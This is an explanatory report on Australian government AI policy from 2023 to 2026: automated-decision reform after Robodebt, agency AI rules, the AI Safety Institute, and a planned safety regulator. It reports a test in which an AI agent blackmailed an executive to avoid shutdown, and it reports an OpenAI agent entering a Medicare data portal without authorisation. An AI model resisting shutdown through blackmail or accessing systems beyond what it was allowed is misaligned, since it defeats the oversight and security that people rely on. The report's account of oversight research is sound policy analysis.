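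Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reported about 125,000 claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. The further compensation averages about $3,800 per claimant.

### The missing legal framework

Only two of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) were directly about automation. Most of the others dealt with ignored legal advice, weak oversight and the treatment of people on benefits. One was to publish more tribunal rulings on social security, because tribunal members had been rejecting debts based on averaged income in decisions that hardly anybody saw.

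Recommendation 17.1 was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected by a decision would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. Under recommendation 17.2, the government would consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from the Senate inquiry into AI, applies the term both to decisions made without a human and to software that recommends a decision to an official or guides them through the facts and law.

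The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. The commission had asked it only to "consider" things, so strictly that was all it agreed to do. But its response also said it had committed to developing a comprehensive legal framework, so it is fair to hold ministers to more than consideration. Brookes's *Robodebt ruins* reports that they set aside over $10 million for the framework and the revival of the Administrative Review Council, an expert watchdog on official decisions. The council had published a report on automated assistance in such decisions in 2004. The previous government abolished the council at about the time Robodebt began.

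Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 that included talks with 46 individuals and organisations and drew over 40 submissions. The summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), stated that the department was still "considering the development" of a framework. In July 2026 six ministers listed a framework for federal agencies among their priorities in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, but it was still to be developed.

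Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, which would require agencies to assess risks before automating a significant decision, tell the people affected and explain the result, and give officials the power to override high-risk systems. It would generally forbid automating discretionary judgements and create a public register of systems, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit. Such bills rarely pass without government support, so this one will probably be most useful as a draft for legislation that ministers have not yet written.

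Chaney's best example was aged care. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that she told Parliament that for most of a year an automated tool had determined how much support older people received at home, and staff could not override results they thought were wrong. She also pointed to tools planned for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. Chaney accepted that automation can apply routine rules faster and more consistently than people. Wright went too far in writing that the government had made no commitment to safeguards, since it had repeatedly made one, though a commitment is of little use to an older person whose funding has just fallen.

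From 10 December 2026, the privacy-policy duty described earlier will cover federal agencies as well as companies. The national privacy regulator published guidance on it in September (OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026)). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty can apply to ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision. It would therefore almost certainly have covered Robodebt. But a privacy policy stating that the agency used tax records to calculate debts would not have revealed the averaging, which is why the commission wanted experts to see the rules themselves.

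Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* examines whether the reforms made or contemplated would prevent another Robodebt. As a tribunal member in 2017, Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He found that the reforms protect individual rights better than before and may help with some systemic harms, but do little about the structural reasons such schemes arise.

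### The DTA's policy for federal agencies

The government moved faster on AI specifically. The DTA's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government took effect in September 2024. It binds federal departments and most agencies, but only encourages compliance by corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the government and include the agency that runs the NDIS. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

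The first version mainly required each agency to name an accountable official within 90 days and publish a transparency statement within six months. The official was a senior person responsible for carrying out the policy. The statement had to describe how the agency used AI, monitored its systems and protected the public, and the agency had to review it at least once a year. These requirements did not prevent an agency from using AI badly, but they let people find out whom to ask about its use.

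Version 2.0, from December 2025, dealt more with individual uses of AI. Agencies must adopt a strategic position on AI, train their staff, name an owner for each significant use and keep an internal register of such uses. The register need not be public, unlike the one in Chaney's bill. Agencies must also assess the impact of a proposed use if, for example, it could cause more than minor harm or would materially influence an official decision. The DTA phased in these duties, and agencies have until 2027 to assess some of the systems they already had.

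The DTA's AI policy would probably not have covered Robodebt. It uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Dividing a salary by 26, as Robodebt did, involves no inference. A fixed formula for aged-care funding would also fall outside the definition, no matter how much money it allocated. An agency could follow the policy and still run another Robodebt, so the stalled framework on automated decisions matters more to most citizens than the DTA's policy does.

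An independent website, the APS AI Tracker, records every change to agencies' transparency statements and marks wording that several agencies share. Its page on DISR, *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, shows that the department describes its own work, such as the AI Safety Institute's testing of frontier models, mostly in its own words. DISR's statement shares its title with those of 11 other agencies and a heading on decision-making with three, including that of Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits. The tracker also labels the passage on following the DTA policy as template language. The shared title is not evidence of copying, and the other matches are to be expected because every agency describes itself under the same policy and classification system.

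Between November 2025 and May 2026, DISR made only small edits to its statement, the largest of which added 437 characters. In August 2026 it added 5,747 characters at once. DISR now states that most of its AI use is drafting, summarising, analysis and searching, that the public does not deal directly with its systems, and that staff review AI output before using it. It does not state how often that review finds a mistake, and staff who approved a hundred summaries a day without changing any would still, on paper, be in control.

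### From the Copilot trial to chief AI officers

In the first half of 2024, the DTA coordinated a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, with more than 7,600 staff in about 60 federal agencies. Evaluators used surveys, interviews and focus groups. Participants estimated that Copilot saved them up to an hour a day on summarising, writing first drafts and finding information. Most said it made them faster and improved their work, and 40% said it let them spend more time on higher-value tasks, but only about a third used it daily.

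An hour would be roughly 13% of a public servant's working day, but the trial is weak evidence that the whole service could save close to that much. The figure was the upper end of what people estimated for particular tasks, and most participants did not use the tool every day. Many had volunteered, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented. Above all, nobody timed the work. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The Treasury's separate evaluation estimated that Copilot would cover its cost if it saved a mid-level official about 13 minutes a week, which seems quite achievable. The trial and the Treasury evaluation both used 2024 tools, which are far behind those that staff can use now.

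Public servants began using AI before the evaluations were finished. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) reports that Steven Kennedy, the head of the prime minister's department, told a meeting in August 2025 that the government had tried and failed to ban personal AI accounts for work. The ban was unenforceable because so many people were already using them. Staff could therefore use commercial chatbots as long as they did not enter classified, identifying or overly specific information. One participant, who had been struggling with data security, was taken aback that personal accounts were being used near government information.

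A better way to keep information out of personal accounts is to offer equally useful tools inside the government's own systems. This was much of the reason for GovAI, a Department of Finance platform that gives agencies shared, secure access to AI tools and training. The APS AI Plan of November 2025 built on GovAI by promising a government chatbot called GovAI Chat, training for all staff, and a committee to review high-risk uses. It also required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Middleton reports that by August 2026 the APS had a central AI portal, a service-wide Copilot licence, and a chief AI officer and "AI champions" in every department.

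The chief AI officer's main job is to get the agency to use AI, whereas the accountable official makes sure the agency follows the DTA's policy. These duties will conflict whenever a promising system has not passed its assessment. In a small agency the same person may well hold both posts, and most of the pressure from above is now to adopt AI.

Security advice has been more cautious. In 2026 the Department of Home Affairs warned in a mandatory advisory that frontier AI was cutting the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it from days to hours. It still told agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). They should first carry out existing basic measures, such as prompt patching, on which the national auditor had already faulted them. That order of priorities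 is sensible, but the shortest patching deadline in the government's standard controls is 48 hours, which is too long if attackers need only a few hours. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

### Parliament's public accounts committee

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines how federal bodies spend money and manage themselves, reported on those bodies' use of AI in early 2025. Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* contains four recommendations, the first of which was to use the annual staff survey to ask public servants which AI tools they use, what they use them for, how much training they have had, and how well they understand the risks. The committee still had to ask for this months after the DTA's policy took effect.

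It also recommended setting up a working group within 12 months to consider standalone legislation, mandatory rules for the public sector and who should enforce them. The rules would limit AI's role in decisions and ban its use for staff surveillance. It further recommended that official guidance define each kind of AI clearly and treat different kinds separately. This has some merit, since a chatbot that drafts emails and a model that selects tax returns for audit are both called AI but have little else in common.

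The committee's boldest proposal was a permanent joint committee on AI with the power to approve or reject federal rules on the public sector's use of AI and statutory appointments directly related to AI. Parliament would gain real control, but it could also veto administrative guidance that officials may need to revise several times a year. The Joint Select Committee on AI that reported in November 2026 is much weaker because it is temporary and can only make recommendations.

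An Australian National Audit Office audit from the same period suggests why the committee was uneasy. It found that the Australian Taxation Office, one of the heaviest users of AI in government, had only partly effective arrangements for governing AI. About three quarters of the AI models the tax office was using lacked a completed data-ethics assessment, although its own rules required one. Version 2.0 of the DTA's policy makes assessment compulsory across the public service, but the tax office had its own requirement for years without meeting it.

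### The ACT government

The DTA's policy does not apply to the ACT government. Little is public about how the territory's own rules work in practice: which AI tools a teacher or nurse may use, what information they may enter, and who has to approve a new system. The territory also has nothing like the federal collection of transparency statements, which lets outsiders compare agencies.

The ACT agreed to the national framework for the assurance of AI in government, which federal, state and territory ministers adopted in June 2024. Assurance means checking, and being able to show, that a system is safe and does what it should. The framework turns Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, including fairness, privacy and the ability to contest a decision, into suggested practices. Under the framework, agencies should scale their checks to the risk, look after their data, and put suitable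 terms in supplier contracts. Each government decides how to apply it, and citizens cannot sue over a breach.

The territory's Human Rights Act 2004 requires public authorities to act compatibly with listed rights, including privacy and equality, and to give those rights proper consideration in their decisions. Suppose a Canberra public hospital uses a model to rank patients waiting for a specialist, and the model ranks people with poor English too low because their referral letters tend to be shorter. The hospital would have to show that it had considered equality before relying on the ranking, and that any limit on the right was reasonable and justified. A patient could complain to the ACT Human Rights Commission or go to the Supreme Court, which can declare the conduct unlawful but cannot award damages.

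Australia has no federal human rights act, so a patient of a federal agency would have to rely on discrimination law or ordinary judicial review. The ACT patient has a stronger legal claim but may never learn that a model was involved. The new federal duty to disclose automated decisions will not cover ACT agencies, which come under the territory's own privacy act. The territory could cheaply fix much of this problem by publishing a list of the AI systems it uses.

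### Defence and AUKUS

The defence portfolio does not have to follow the DTA's policy, but may adopt parts of it. Its best-known public document on AI use is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the department's scientists published in 2021 after a workshop in Canberra with about a hundred people from the military, universities, industry and government. It is built around five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record what it did.

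The method comes with a checklist for developers, a matrix for recording each risk and who has to deal with it, and a more demanding plan for projects that raise serious legal or ethical issues. For software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, the project team would have to say who is responsible for a misidentification, test how the software performs in dust or at night, and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct a mistake. The report stated that it was not official policy, and Defence has published little about its current internal rules or how often projects use the method.

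The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review whether any new weapon would be lawful. In 2023, Australia also endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The public cannot check whether Australia complies with either. Some secrecy about weapons is unavoidable, but it makes independent oversight inside government more important.

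Much of Defence's AI work with allies falls under AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first pillar will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second pillar, Pillar II, covers sharing other military technology, including AI and autonomous systems, cyber and quantum technology. In the first joint AI trial, in England in April 2023, the three countries flew drones and drove ground vehicles together to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. A later trial in South Australia tested whether autonomous vehicles could keep working under electronic attack. The partners have also worked on common algorithms to process sonar data on their maritime patrol aircraft, so each can use data from the others' sensors.

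Retraining a model in flight is militarily useful because an enemy can defeat a model trained on last month's images by changing a vehicle's camouflage. But it is hard to reconcile with the usual method of assurance, which is to test a system and then approve it. The model that identifies a target may have changed in the hours since it passed its tests, and if an ally retrained it, Australian officers may not know what data was used. This makes the last of the five questions in the 2021 method, about records, the hardest to answer.

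## The AI Safety Institute, the Medicare breach and the planned regulator, 2025 to 2026

### The campaign for an institute

Since 2023, campaigners had pressed the government to prepare for the most dangerous possibilities of AI. The charity Good Ancestors, which recommends policies for improving humanity's long-term future, did much of the organising. According to its submission on cyber security strategy, *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity had worked on AI policy since it was created and helped to organise Australians for AI Safety, which collects signatures for open letters. The group's first letter, in July 2023, asked the government to accept that AI might cause a catastrophe, to work with other countries to prevent one, and to support safety research. By the 2025 election, the group was asking more specifically for an AI safety institute and an AI act with mandatory guardrails.

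*Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on the government's 2024 cyber security bills, also recommended an AI safety institute to evaluate models and warn policymakers about coming capabilities. It proposed that the notes explaining the bills mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. It also proposed that Australian AI safety scientists join international talks, including with China.

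The government announced an institute on 25 November 2025 and dropped the guardrails a week later. It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to the decision to create the institute. Officials presented the institute to ministers as a way to reaffirm commitments that Australia had made at international AI summits, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025). The department removed several passages of advice before releasing the briefings, so they cannot settle the question. But the campaigners had relied on the same commitments, particularly the declaration that Australia signed in Seoul in May 2024. They probably made it harder for ministers to let that promise lapse, though nobody has shown that they changed a minister's mind.

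### A small branch of the industry department

The Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), a branch of DISR, received $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year, with $7.9 million a year to follow. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including office and equipment, the initial grant would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Canada, with a somewhat larger economy, gave its institute C$50 million over five years in 2024, and Britain began with £100 million in 2023.

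The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned four teams. The Emerging AI Risks team follows new developments and reports of harm, and the Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests advanced models. The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and regulators and deals with the intelligence services. The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests from the rest of government and tracks how agencies and regulators respond to the risks they have heard about.

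If the testers found that a new model gave a novice usable help in breaking into hospital computers, the advisory team would warn the health department and the security agencies, and the engagement team would record how they responded. The National AI Centre would turn the finding into advice for businesses, since the institute offers no advisory service to the public. But none of these bodies could order the developer to fix or withdraw the model. According to the briefings, the institute has no statutory powers and does not enforce compliance.

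Australia's AI Safety Institute also has no legal right to see a model before release. Its *About us* page mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, which normally depend on both sides' goodwill. Britain's institute also sits within a government department and relies largely on voluntary access, so neither arrangement is unusual. But Britain's institute can offer the companies far more in return, including a large staff of specialists who can find flaws the developers missed.

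Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, named Kate Conroy as the institute's leader in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in July 2026. Paul Salmon, who works in human factors, the study of how people and complex systems work and fail together, was about to start as its head of safety science research. Other staff had worked at Google DeepMind and the British institute. Charlton said the AISI had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations, but did not say which models or what the tests had found.

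Foreign partners may matter more to the AISI than to a larger institute, because it can use their methods and results instead of repeating their work. Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026 to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. It was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In the network's joint exercises, Australian researchers have helped test models in different languages and examine whether AI agents, which act with little supervision, leak data or assist fraud.

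### Research in Sydney and elsewhere

Much of the technical work takes place outside Canberra. The AISI's project on interacting agents is with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group in Sydney. Companies are beginning to let agents negotiate, place orders and answer customers, often by dealing with other companies' agents, and testing each agent alone will not show how the agents behave together. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, in which every driver can obey the rules and still end up in gridlock.

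For example, suppose a purchasing agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its orders, and a second agent checks its work and catches 90% of serious mistakes. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of orders go wrong. But if both are built on the same model, the second may misunderstand an order in the same way as the first, and the error rate could be close to 5%. The project also covers how a malicious instruction given to one agent can spread to others. It aims to produce a framework for finding such risks. The framework may be difficult to apply, because no single company can see the whole network and there may be nobody to hold responsible.

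The second project is on alignment, which means whether AI systems pursue the goals people intended. The science agency CSIRO leads it, with support from the AISI and British partners. The project deals with the difficulty of supervising AI. A person can check a short program written by AI but not a million lines of code, and a system that is better than its supervisor at a task may make mistakes the supervisor can't recognise. Researchers elsewhere have tried to get round this by having one model criticise another's work, or by dividing a task into parts small enough for a person to check. Charlton expected the first results from the Australian project by the end of 2026.

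Other Australian safety research has little to do with the federal government. At the University of Melbourne, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his colleagues used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on geometry, to detect the stages at which a neural network acquires new structure during training. The field's main national meeting, Australia's AI Safety Forum, is in Sydney, and the AISI is a sponsor.

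### The case for existing regulators

Charlton defended an institute without powers in his speech at the forum. He divided AI risks into two "horizons". The near one covers familiar harms, such as unsafe medical software, harmful surveillance of workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can explain. The far one covers agents acting with less and less oversight, terrorists getting help with biological weapons, mass persuasion and, above all, systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

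He wanted every relevant regulator to deal with AI in its own field, under existing laws and with new powers where needed. He said this would mean faster rules, not fewer, applied by people who already understood their sectors. This is a good argument in the near term, because the regulator of medical devices already knows what a dangerous diagnostic error looks like, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

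The argument is weak when applied to the far horizon, the subject of most of Charlton's speech, because no existing regulator was responsible for checking frontier models before release. The Productivity Commission's argument was weak for the same reason. Charlton compared alignment to airworthiness and said that Australia should not let unaligned systems into critical infrastructure. But aircraft need a certificate because the law requires one and a regulator can ground those without it. Treating AI the same way would require a similar power, which his government had decided not to create.

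Charlton gave three examples of misaligned behaviour, all from games or tests. In the most alarming, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down. It used blackmail in 96% of trials. Charlton said that this was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He said researchers were finding these failures in testing "before they can be discovered in the wild". He did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June.

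### The July speech

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese established the Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and announced binding Australian Standards for AI. He did so in the University of Sydney speech in which he promised artists control of their work. Ministers had until then dealt with AI issue by issue. Albanese thought it needed the coordination that earlier governments had given to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. The Office would coordinate the design of the standards, and he aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

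Apart from copyright, the standards Albanese described were mostly about data centres. Large ones would have to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, put at least as much energy into it as they took out, and minimise their water use. Rules would also govern where companies could build them. He argued that because AI companies need land, power and computing sites, a country like Australia has a chance to set terms before they build, which it had failed to do with social media.

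This argument works for companies that want to build in Australia, but the government has much less influence over a company that trains and runs its models abroad and sells Australians access over the internet. Albanese also said his government would not "try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". The speech proposed no duty to test frontier models or report accidents.

### The Medicare breach

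OpenAI told the government in September that one of its agents had entered a federal data portal without authorisation three months earlier. The portal belonged to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the use of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public. Albanese said that the direct consequences were minor but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

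OpenAI's handling of the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that OpenAI sent its notification to a generic public inbox. The company apologised for the breach and its slow response. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

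It is unclear whether anyone broke Australian law. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person did and what that person intended or knowingly risked. If an employee had told the agent to break into the portal, prosecutors would have had a familiar kind of case. An agent that found its own way in cannot be a defendant, and its developer may not have known what it was doing. Several Australian AI experts still called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically committed an offence, he did not answer directly.

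The government commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies in September, and on 10 November it published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and others concerned criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors need not show that managers knew about the bribe, but the company escapes liability if it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent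 it.

Much would depend on what courts considered reasonable in a field where standard precautions change every few months. The government has also accepted only a recommendation to "consider options" for criminal law. The same weak wording has allowed the framework for automated decisions to be delayed since Robodebt.

Albanese suggested that national security was the reason for withholding the full review. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and that the responsible agencies were among the best in the world. Outsiders cannot check this. The conclusion is also awkward because the agencies were assessing themselves, and the breach came to light through an email from the intruder's developer.

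### Six duties and a regulator

Albanese announced on the same day that the Australian Standards for AI would include safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to So, the companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model;
2. identify and reduce serious risks from their models;
3. notify the government of cyber security incidents;
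4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain a framework for safety, security and risk management;
6. adapt as standards and technology change.

The AISI would assess the models, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government has not yet said how large they would be. Companies may be more open with testers who cannot fine them, but this benefit of separating the two jobs will shrink if the testers' findings go straight to the regulator.

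None of this is law. The regulator needs legislation that the government has yet to introduce, although some reports in November described it as already established. Until Parliament passes that legislation, a frontier company that suffered another such breach would have no specific duty under these standards to tell anyone in Canberra.

The plan is narrower and firmer than the guardrails of 2024. The new duties apply only to the handful of companies, nearly all foreign, that make the most capable models, so the vendor of the CV software in the earlier example would still have no duty to test it for bias. The government has therefore abandoned Charlton's approach for frontier models, where it was weakest, but kept it for familiar harms.

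The notification duty would have made the clearest difference in June, provided that OpenAI had noticed the breach promptly. It will be hard to draft, because the government wants reports of misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins, and models often depart from their instructions in trivial ways. Too low a threshold would bring the regulator thousands of reports about ignored formatting requests, but limiting the duty to proven damage would exclude the near misses that give the most useful warning. The duty to allow assessment also needs clarifying, since it could mean only letting the AISI test a model or also waiting for its verdict before release.

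The AISI will also need more people. It received its budget as an advisory branch, before anyone proposed that it assess every frontier company's models under a binding law. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified testers and investigators were in the plan. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, and that the country needed to attract the computing used for training. Training in Australia would give the government more leverage, but her claim is too strong, because a company that earns money from Australian customers already has something to lose if it ignores a fine or a ban.

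### The joint committee and its dissenter

Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August. Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party chaired it, with the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam as her deputy. On 12 October they sent Albanese a letter with early recommendations. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted a prompt review of the protections on all government data. Companies would have to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

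Placing experts inside companies would have gone further than the six duties that the government announced four weeks later. A resident expert might have learned of the June breach from colleagues, whereas an outside assessor sees a finished model for a limited time. But resident experts can come to identify with the company they work in, as some critics say bank supervisors do.

David Pocock, an independent senator for the ACT and a member of the committee, complained that the prime minister's office had vetted the letter. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP, supports part of this complaint, as AAP saw a marked-up copy on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Briskey and Duniam insisted the committee was working independently. The recipient's office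 reviewed the advice before it was sent, which is a poor way to run an independent inquiry. The copy does not show whether the committee changed anything as a result, and Pocock himself said the chair had no time to consider changes.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, also criticised the committee's questioning. He wrote after Kwon's appearance that it was disappointing that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied any harder questions himself. The complaint was odd, because witnesses are not responsible for writing the committee's questions.

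The final report, on 24 November, made more than 40 recommendations. The committee endorsed the safety regulator Albanese had already announced and asked for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). It also wanted employers to consult staff before introducing AI at work. It supported data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, and wanted national standards for their effects on energy, water and local communities, and computing capacity reserved for domestic use (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*).

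Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. He said he was "really concerned that the major parties are not taking the risks of AI seriously", according to *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper that relays his statement. He called for stricter safeguards, a 5% levy on data centres' revenue and a pause on approving new centres until binding rules were in place. He also opposed any change to copyright law without full public consultation and the consent of most rights-holders.

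Much of the dissent is about who bears the burden of the AI boom through power prices, water use and lost jobs, but it also matters for safety. If the government is eager to attract frontier training, companies can threaten to go elsewhere whenever a safety rule looks expensive. Labor and the Coalition both want that investment, and together they can pass the legislation without Pocock's vote.
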